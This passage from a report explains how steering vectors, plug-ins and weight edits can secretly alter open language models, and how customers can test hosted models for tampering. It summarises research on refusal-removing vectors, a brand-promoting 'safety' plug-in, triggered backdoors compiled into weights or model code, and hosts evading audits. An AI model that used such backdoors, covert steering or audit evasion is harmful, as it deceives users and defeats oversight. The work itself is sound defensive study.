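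Aidakhmetov and colleagues also considered how an attacker might get past a user who rejects suspicious vectors. In a test on the lower-case vector for Llama, they kept the cosine at or below 0.10 so that the vector would pass a threshold set at that value. Harmful compliance was then 5.7 percent, barely above the original vector's 4.3 percent, so for this one vector the attacker couldn't both pass the check and keep the effect.

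The defence removes only a direction that the user has thought to look for. Other researchers have found families of directions that control refusal, and a vector that slants political answers might have no component along any of them. The team studied only refusal, on models with at most 8 billion weights.

Testing on harmful requests needs no geometry. Even at the lowest compliance rate in the study, 20 percent, the chance that at least one of 20 harmful requests gets through is

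1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 98.8%

The user should put the same requests to the model without the vector, because some models sometimes comply without it. This test takes little effort, and anyone who downloads a vector should run it. Like the geometric defence, it can miss a hidden change, since a tester who asks only harmful questions won't learn how the vector affects advice about cars.

All these precautions depend on the publisher supplying the texts. An attacker who publishes only a vector doesn't need to alter any texts, because nobody can check where the numbers came from.

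### Eight steering libraries

A plug-in gives the attacker more freedom because it contains code as well as numbers, and that code can control when steering happens. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source libraries for creating or applying steering vectors. Part of the audit covered pickle, a Python file format that can run code when someone opens a file.

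| Library | Format of the steering file | Can loading it run code? | Access to other files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| steering-vectors | Pickle | Yes | Yes |
| pyreft | Pickle | Yes | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON or pickle | Yes | Yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF or JSON | Yes | Yes |
| repeng | GGUF | No | Yes |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON and PyTorch files | No | Yes |
| IBM activation-steering | JSON | No | Yes |
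| llama.cpp control vectors | GGUF | No | No |

All eight tools load steering files without checking a digital signature or a hash. They also allow reading and writing at any layer, don't limit the size of an edit, and don't monitor for abnormal activations while the model runs.

A steering library has to write to the residual stream, so access to a layer isn't a flaw in itself. But a library could restrict a plug-in to the layer it declares or cap its strength, and none of these libraries does either. The steering files also lack signatures, though the libraries' own code can be better protected. For example, PyPI publishes hashes and a signed record for the vLLM-lens package.

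The number of libraries that can run code when they load a file is less certain. Yan and colleagues attribute the danger to four "pickle-based" libraries, but their table lists EasySteer's formats as GGUF and JSON, neither of which is pickle. PyTorch files commonly use pickle, yet the audit marks the library that loads them as safe. Newer versions of PyTorch open such files in a restricted mode by default, which may explain the safe rating.

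### A safety plug-in that also advertises

The team then built a plug-in that made a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, which was its stated purpose. It also covertly steered the model towards a chosen brand on shopping questions. The attacker in this scenario is an ordinary plug-in developer with consumer-grade hardware and copies of the open models that users are likely to run.

The tests covered five models with 3 to 14 billion weights and six drink, sportswear and car brands. The table shows how often each model refused unsafe requests and how often it mentioned the chosen brand when asked a neutral question. Each range runs from the brand with the lowest rate to the brand with the highest.

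| Model | Refusals without plug-in | Refusals with plug-in | Brand mentions without plug-in | Brand mentions with plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 100% | 4–58% | 62–96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 98% | 9–49% | 89–100% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 4–47% | 76–87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 98% | 9–60% | 67–84% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92% | 96% | 11–53% | 69–87% |

The paper's headline success rate is "up to 97.8%", for Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1-8B, although its results for Nike on the same model reach 100 percent. These rates include mentions that would have occurred anyway. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned Coca-Cola in 26.7 percent of answers without any plug-in, so the plug-in accounts for about 71 percentage points. The reported rates differ by multiples of about 2.2 points, which suggests only 45 questions per brand, but that is enough to detect effects this large.

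A user who tested the advertised function would have found that it worked well, especially on the Mistral model. A cruder attack that simply added the refusal and advertising vectors together would have been easier to catch. On the smallest Llama model, it reduced refusals to between 56 and 68 percent, below the unmodified model's 74 percent. The plug-in avoided this by applying only one of the two vectors at a time, depending on the request.

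As a defence, the team proposes software that monitors the activations during a run and suppresses unusual edits. They report that it cut the success rate by 80 percent in the configuration they tested, but they give no breakdown by model or brand. The figure is also hard to interpret, because an 80 percent cut would lower the 97.8 percent success rate to about 20 percent, below the unmodified model's 26.7 percent. Either the figure comes from another configuration, or the defence also suppressed mentions of the brand that the unmodified model would have made.

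It would help to know how the defence affects legitimate steering, which is an unusual edit too. The defence also needs protection from the plug-in, because a malicious plug-in could switch off the monitoring if both run in the same process with the same permissions.

Signatures wouldn't have stopped this attack either. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, so it would reveal tampering with an honest developer's plug-in. But here the developer is the attacker and can sign the malicious version. Users would at least know who was responsible if the platform had checked the developer's identity.

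### Files that run code when they load

A file that runs code when loaded is a separate danger from a harmful vector. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and the program that loads the file carries them out. An attacker can add other instructions, such as one to copy the server's credentials.

A harmful vector can change only what the model computes, but code in a pickle file can do anything that the account loading it is allowed to do. The code runs when the file is loaded, before the model answers any questions. If the serving process loads the file, the attacker's code has runtime access and can install a steering hook, among other things.

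The usual remedy is a file format that holds numbers and labels but no instructions. The best known for model weights is Hugging Face's safetensors. Model hubs also scan uploaded files for suspicious code. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) stresses that these measures address only what happens when a file loads, not how the model behaves afterwards. For example, a vector that removes refusals works just as well when it is stored in a safetensors file.

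Signing would help users detect files that someone altered after publication. Hugging Face has introduced model signing, but according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), few publishers have adopted it and there is no cross-platform standard for verifying models. A firm that collects models from several sources therefore has to keep its own list of trusted hashes.

### Turning steering into a weight edit

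The last carrier is the model file. Anyone who can steer a model with a fixed vector can get the same behaviour permanently by changing the weights. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat steering as a special case of a weight update. Before releasing a new version, a developer could replace a layer's stored bias b with b + αv, which adds the vector v, scaled by α, at every token. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this edit changes 4,096 numbers. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains two thin matrices in place of a full one, would use 131,072 at a typical size (rank 16), and retraining the whole layer would change almost 17 million.

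Adding a steering vector to a bias in the model file has the same effect as live steering only if live steering would use the same vector at every token and for every request. Once the vector is in the bias, nobody can turn it off for one customer or adjust its strength without editing the file again.

Removing a direction also has a permanent equivalent. Each attention or MLP part of a layer ends by multiplying an internal vector t by a matrix W and adding the result to the residual stream x. Let r̂ be the direction to remove, with length one, and suppose that x has no component along it, so r̂ᵀx = 0. Removing r̂ after the addition gives

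x + Wt − r̂r̂ᵀ(x + Wt) = x + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t

The term r̂r̂ᵀx has dropped out because it is zero. The model would compute the right-hand side without any steering if someone replaced W with

W′ = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The new stream again has no component along r̂, so the same argument applies to the next part of the model, and so on to the end. This is the proof by Arditi and colleagues that the two methods are equivalent. For the argument to start, the vectors that represent the tokens need the same treatment, as do any biases that the model adds to the stream.

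For example, let r̂ = (1, 0) and t = (1, 1), and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Then Wt = (3, 3), and removing its component along r̂ leaves (0, 3). The edited matrix W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), so W′t is also (0, 3).

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses steering during a run and editing the weights interchangeably, but notes that they correspond to different threat models. Steering requires continued control of the serving process, whereas a weight edit requires write access only once, at any time before the server loads the file, and no special software afterwards. But the edit leaves evidence, because the edited file has a different hash.

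A file's hash can reveal tampering only if the victim has a trustworthy hash to compare it with. Someone who downloads a developer's official release can use the hash the developer published. But many people download versions that others have fine-tuned or compressed. Those files legitimately differ from the original, and their only published hash comes from whoever made them.

### A backdoor in the weights

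Testers can easily find a permanent edit that removes refusals for everyone by sending a few harmful requests. To make the edit harder to find, an attacker can make it depend on a trigger, such as a rare string of letters, which makes it a backdoor. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with a vector that weakens refusal in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*. They assume the attacker can change the weights before deployment, as a third-party supplier, an insider or a compromised intermediary might.

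The researchers calculated the edit so that it would have almost no effect on text without the trigger. They measured success with StrongREJECT, a test that counts an answer only if it gives real help with a harmful request.

| Model | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers, altered model without trigger | Harmful answers, altered model with trigger | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
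| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.4% | 2.3% | 53.5% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9% | 6.3% | 45.7% | 97.2% |

The last column averages three tests of instruction following, truthfulness and arithmetic. Without the calculation that keeps the edit inactive on ordinary text, the Llama-3 model gave harmful answers 63.7 percent of the time even when the trigger was absent. It also kept only 61.2 percent of its general ability, and buyers would have noticed both problems quickly.

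The concealment was imperfect. On a different set of harmful requests, the altered Llama-3 model complied 25.4 percent of the time without the trigger, compared with 17.8 percent for the original. A buyer with a trusted copy of the original could detect a difference of that size, but not its cause.

Yin and colleagues tried three defences on the Llama-3 model. Two look for triggers in the input, and the third adds a safety reminder to the prompt. The defences reduced the attack's success rate with the trigger from 53.5 percent to between 10.6 and 14.5 percent, still far above the original model's 1 percent. The researchers call for signed model files, tighter control over who can write to them, builds that others can reproduce, and safety tests beyond the standard ones.

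Searching for the trigger works only if it is very short. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a tester could try each one with a harmful request in a reasonable time. Testing all of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences would take about 67 years at a million tests per second.

### A backdoor in the model's code

Many downloaded models come with weights and code that specifies how the layers are arranged. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) hid a steering vector in this code. They studied vision-language models, which connect text with images and can, for example, answer questions about a photograph. The altered code adds the vector to the residual stream only when a chosen word appears in the question.

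The attacker needs to control the model package before its release, but has no access to the victim's data, prompts or servers. In one experiment, the hidden vector made two models refuse innocent questions when the trigger was present. Qwen3-VL-8B refused every question in both test sets. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, refused 98.7 percent in one set and 99.8 percent in the other. Accuracy without the trigger stayed the same.

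The trigger here was the word "image", which anyone testing such a model would use within minutes. In experiments with image generators, the team used a less conspicuous trigger, the word "of" with its Latin "o" replaced by the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. They also designed versions that name BMW as the maker of other companies' cars, misjudge harmful pictures, or change how many men and women appear in search results.

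Loading such a package from Hugging Face normally requires the user to turn on an option called "trust remote code", which lets the publisher's code run. Well-known models from Microsoft and Salesforce also need this option, so users get used to turning it on. Storing the weights in a safe format doesn't help, because the code can use weights that are harmless on their own in a harmful way. Further training by the user wouldn't remove the backdoor either, because the part that detects the trigger has no trainable weights.

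People can look for this backdoor by reading the code, which they can't do for one in the weights. But Briglia and colleagues wrote theirs to resemble an ordinary calculation, and they cite earlier studies in which reviewers struggled to find such additions. They propose an audit that inspects the code and tracks the model's internal states to see whether some inputs cause an unexpected change. If a model uses a standard design, the user can also load its weights with the library's own code, which should leave out the added step.

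### Ordinary poisoned training

An attacker with write access to a model can fine-tune it instead of steering it. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She fine-tuned an open-weight model on poisoned examples, and after ten of them it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

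An attacker can fine-tune a backdoor into a model without knowing anything about activations, layers or directions. Yin and colleagues compared this method with a more difficult steering-based edit on Llama-3-8B. The fine-tuned backdoor succeeded nearly as often on StrongREJECT, at 44.7 percent against 53.5. But fine-tuning lowered the model's score on school arithmetic from 74.6 to 48.8 percent, while the steering-based edit left it at 74.0. A buyer who ran standard tests would have had good reason to reject the fine-tuned version.

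The comparison covers only one fine-tuning recipe, and a more patient attacker could probably do less damage to the model. The low-effort method would still be good enough for many purposes, because a model that occasionally writes insecure code looks much like any other model that makes mistakes.

### Cases outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a malicious steering vector or plug-in in real use, and no confirmed case appears to be public. The researchers carried out the experimental attacks themselves, and Briglia and colleagues kept their altered LLaVA model in a private repository. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because users of the eight audited libraries have little to alert them to such an attack.

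Attackers have used similar routes to spread ordinary malicious code, not steering vectors. The security company JFrog reported malicious pickle files on public model hubs in 2024, and the compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 put malicious code into software that many AI services had installed. The brand experiment suggests a commercial motive for using a steering vector, since a company could profit if a model recommended its products for months.

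## How can a customer check that a hosted model has not been altered?

Customers can detect some changes to a hosted model from its answers alone, but such tests cannot rule out steering that affects only a few topics or customers. Stronger checks repeat the model's calculation on trusted weights, or have the server's hardware sign a record of the software it loaded. These checks usually need help from the host or the developer.

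An API customer sees the text of each answer, a model name and, on some services, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Steering does not change the name, and the host does not share its logs.

The simplest checks, asking a model about itself and running a standard test, are not much use. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, questioned four open models. The models named their family and developer but could rarely give their size, and they usually claimed to be another company's model when given a false system prompt. Test scores barely changed when the team stored a model's weights less precisely. Llama-3-70B fell from 78.2 to 77.8 percent on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge.

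### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a comparison of two collections of answers. The customer puts the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy, such as the published weights of an open model. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token, and then computes

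D = (average matches within the trusted set) + (average matches within the host's set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 30 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 25. Then D = 30 + 30 − (2 × 25) = 10. If the host serves the same model, D should be close to zero. To learn how large D can get by chance, the customer shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes D each time. If the real D is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled values, the customer concludes that the models differ, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

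With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected altered models at a median rate of 77.4 percent. The alterations included watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written, and less precise weights. In summer 2024 the team applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

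The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code even when the prompts were Wikipedia passages. It might detect steering too, because a vector added to every request could have similarly broad effects.

Cai and colleagues found the test much weaker in other conditions. For smaller models, it detected lower-precision weights less than 20 percent of the time. For larger models, it did no better than chance when the host used the altered model for only 20 percent of requests.

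If the host alters only a fraction f of its answers, the average answer moves f times as far from the trusted one as it would if the host altered them all. D is a squared distance, so it is multiplied by f², and the customer needs roughly 1/f² times as many answers to detect the change. If the host alters 20 percent of its answers, the customer needs 25 times as many, or 6,250 instead of 250. At 2 percent, the customer needs about 625,000.

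### False alarms from honest hosts

Honest hosts also change a model's answers, for example by adding their own system prompt. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that with hidden system prompts, Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged an honest host in 67 percent of cases, and another text-based test did so in 53 percent.

An alternative test ignores the wording of answers. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model picks. Different models tend to pick different tools, and hidden prompts rarely change their choices. The test told apart all 630 pairs of different models and had a false-alarm rate of 7 percent with hidden prompts. But a test that tolerates changes of tone and instruction might also miss a vector that shifts a model's political opinions without changing which calendar program it picks.

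*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual odd answers instead. The tester runs each answer through the claimed model's weights and computes

z = (how improbable the answer is − how improbable a typical answer is) / (standard deviation)

The tester then picks the temperature that brings the average z closest to zero, which cancels out most settings that affect all answers alike, and counts the answers with z above 3. With 200 requests, 10 percent of them answered by a cheaper model, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. It never detected the substitution in one case, where the cheaper model was the previous release of the same model. The false alarm rate stayed below 7 percent on all 26 honest services. Choosing the temperature this way might also partly cancel out mild steering of every request.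 Steering of a few requests would stand out only if the answers were improbable enough.

### Comparing a host with its own past

A customer without a trusted copy of the model can still compare today's answers with last month's. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give insiders and compromised supply chains among their reasons for wanting cheap, continuous checks. They send the letter "x" many times and average the probabilities of the likely first tokens of the reply. This could reveal a single step of fine-tuning, but it requires the service to return probabilities, and only 23 percent of the working services they tried on OpenRouter did.

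A second method needs only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie for first place. A prompt that puts the toy model in state (1, 0.5) is an example, because "yes" and "no" both score 1. If someone adds the vector (0.01, 0) to that state, the probability of "yes" at the normal temperature of 1 rises only from 0.50 to 0.5025. At a temperature of 0.001, the lead of 0.01 becomes a lead of 10, and the probability rises to 0.99995. A customer using that temperature would have received a mixture of both answers before the change, but would almost always get "yes" after it.

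The team found border inputs on 78 percent of 131 services. However, the customer needs to be able to set a very low temperature, which some newer models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, may not allow.

| Source | What it compares | Answers per check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Matching tokens, host and trusted copy | 250 | Median detection rate 77.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Choice of tools, host and trusted copy | 1,000 | All 630 pairs of models told apart |
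| *API-TAIL* | Improbable answers, using trusted weights | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Token probabilities, now and earlier | 10, of one token | AUC 0.92 |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | Border inputs, now and earlier | 15, of one token | AUC 0.90 |

AUC is the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The teams tested different changes, so the rows are not a ranking.

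None of these studies reports a test on a steered model. A steering vector applied to every request would probably change the first token's probabilities, so a customer who checked every hour might well notice when it was turned on. They would miss steering that was already active when they recorded their baseline answers.

A customer who detected a change also wouldn't know its cause, because a new GPU, a software update and a steering vector can all trigger the same alert. Over four months, the token-probability method flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 services. When the team asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

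A host that wants to deceive its customers can treat test requests differently. For example, it could recognise a lone "x" or a famous exam question as a test and leave the model unsteered for that request. Steering tools that switch edits on and off per request make this easy. Testers can make it harder by using an ordinary account and sending prompts that look like normal traffic. Even so, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing a test does not certify that a host serves the model faithfully.

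### A change that affects one prompt in a thousand

Suppose that steering affects 1 in 1,000 prompts of the kind a tester uses. The chance of meeting at least one of them in n independent prompts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

or 2,995 prompts. Asking the same question again doesn't help, since a prompt that fails to trigger the change will normally fail again. The 250 answers in Model Equality Testing come from only 25 prompts, which have a 2.5 percent chance of including an affected one.

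The tester must also recognise the altered answer. If they notice only one in five altered answers, the effective rate falls to 1 in 5,000 and the number of prompts needed rises to 14,978. They may notice even fewer. In the brand experiment described earlier, the unmodified Llama model already mentioned Coca-Cola in 27 percent of answers, so no single mention could prove tampering. Statistical tests don't help either, because one odd answer in 3,000 hardly changes an average.

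The calculation assumes that at least some of the tester's prompts are affected. If the trigger is a rare string, a particular customer's name or a date next year, the tester's prompts may never include it, however many they send. Testing will also miss the change if the operator steers the model only for one customer's account and the tester uses another. The affected customer could do better by saving their own conversations and having someone check them.

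### Repeating the calculation

Someone with the same weights can rerun a saved conversation and check whether the answer matches. However, even an unaltered model can give different answers when rerun. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result, and a busy server changes that order from one batch to the next. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang now offer a mode that prevents this variation between batches, but different hardware and software can still give different numbers.

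Karvonen and colleagues work around the problem by making the deliberate randomness repeatable. Many engines pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the host and the verifier start from the same seed, they get the same random numbers. The verifier then runs the whole conversation through a trusted model at once, which is faster than generating it, and compares each token with the one that model would have picked. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens match, and most mismatches are near-ties.

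In the toy model, "yes" and "no" both score 1. If the seed gives random numbers of 0.2 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", the totals without steering are 1.2 and 1.9, so the model should answer "no". Steering with 2 × (1, 0) raises the total for "yes" to 3.2, so the customer receives "yes". The verifier finds that the total for "yes" should have been 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7 below the total for "no", far more than rounding would explain. The customer should choose the seed, because otherwise a host could try many seeds until it found one that made its preferred answer pass the check.

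The method distinguished 4-bit weights from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It had more trouble detecting small deviations on one model when the unaltered runs came from a mixture of GPUs, and weak steering could go undetected for the same reason. The reported tests covered reduced precision, wrong sampling settings and simulated bugs, but not steering.

A version of the check that compares activations needed only two tokens. The host multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix and sends the short result as a fingerprint, which the verifier recomputes. However, a host could write an answer with a steered model, run the unsteered model over the finished text, and send the fingerprints from that second run, which would all be correct. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of using a cheaper model, because the host has to run the expensive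 one anyway. But a host that steers isn't trying to save money, so the extra cost may not deter it.

Anyone can do these checks on an open-weight model, and at temperature zero they don't need a seed from the host. API customers of a closed model can't do them because they don't have the weights. The developer could check a cloud company's copy for them, but if the developer also runs the servers, it would be checking itself. A trusted third party would need both the weights and the customer's conversations, which may be confidential. Recomputation also can't detect a backdoor in the reference weights, because the host's copy and the reference copy would both reproduce it.

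Cryptography may eventually let customers check an answer without seeing the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system in which the host commits to every step of a calculation and then proves a sample of them. For one run of Llama-2-70B, verification took 46 seconds, but producing the run and its proof took about 13.9 hours, after 5.4 hours of preparation. The host proved 5 of 163 pieces. If steering falsified only one piece and the five were chosen at random, a single check would have about a 3 percent chance of detecting the change.

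### A signed statement from the hardware

Remote attestation lets a customer check what software a distant machine has loaded. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the host's administrators cannot read or change from outside. On a typical server the check works as follows:

1. The host starts a virtual machine in the protected area. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
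2. The customer sends a random number, so that the host can't reply with an old statement.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The GPU signs a separate report about itself.
4. The customer checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the value that someone they trust has published for the approved software.
5. If everything matches, the customer sends the request through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

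*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that this protection extends to the weights, activations and key-value cache, both in GPU memory and on the links between chips. An administrator outside the protected area therefore can't add a steering vector to them. Protection reduced output by only 3 percent when Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests.

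The guarantee covers only what the hardware measured. Systems often build a measurement from several components, one at a time:

new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next component)

If the measured components are the operating system, the serving engine and the weight file, changing one bit in any of them changes the final value. A plug-in or steering vector that the engine later reads from another disk does not change that value, so the approved software must either refuse such files or measure them before loading them.

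A matching measurement also doesn't mean the software is harmless. If the approved version contains a steering tool, the server will pass every check while steering the model, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that building it produces the published hash.

Attestation also does not protect software that has a security flaw, as the attack on the confidential-computing host NEAR AI showed. An intruder also compromised a server at Phala, which sells the same kind of service. Among the large developers, Apple built its Private Cloud Compute service on attestation, and an iPhone sends requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Cai and colleagues considered adoption by hosts the main obstacle.

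The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered keys that sign attestations. With such a key, a host could show customers the expected measurement while running different software. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most intruders but not the host's own staff.

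### Asking the model whether someone is steering it

A model can sometimes detect edits to its activations. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in 2025 by adding a vector for a concept to a model's residual stream and asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best.

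Later studies confirmed the effect in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. It traced the ability to features that respond to a disturbance and switch off a default answer of "no". Models without chat training lacked this mechanism. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) extended Lindsey's 50 concepts to 821. However, it counted only coherent answers and denials, and strong steering often garbled the output. If 40 percent of answers are unusable and the model detects steering in 20 percent of the rest, a user would get a correct warning only 12 percent of the time.

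Training makes models much better at detecting injected vectors. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to do this. The best detected 95.5 percent of the vectors, named the concept in 71.2 percent of cases and raised no false alarms on clean inputs. But the trained models were also easier to steer than before, on both factual and safety tests.

The model's own report is still weak evidence for a customer, because the operator controls the computation that produces it. An operator could add a second vector that makes the model deny being steered, or turn steering off whenever someone asks about it. The risk-taking experiments described earlier also showed that steering can change what a model does without changing how it describes itself.

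An alarm would be weak evidence of steering if steering is rare. If a test produces no false alarms in 100 clean conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Suppose the rate is 1 percent, the model detects 95.5 percent of steering, and someone steers 1 conversation in 10,000. Then fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be genuine.
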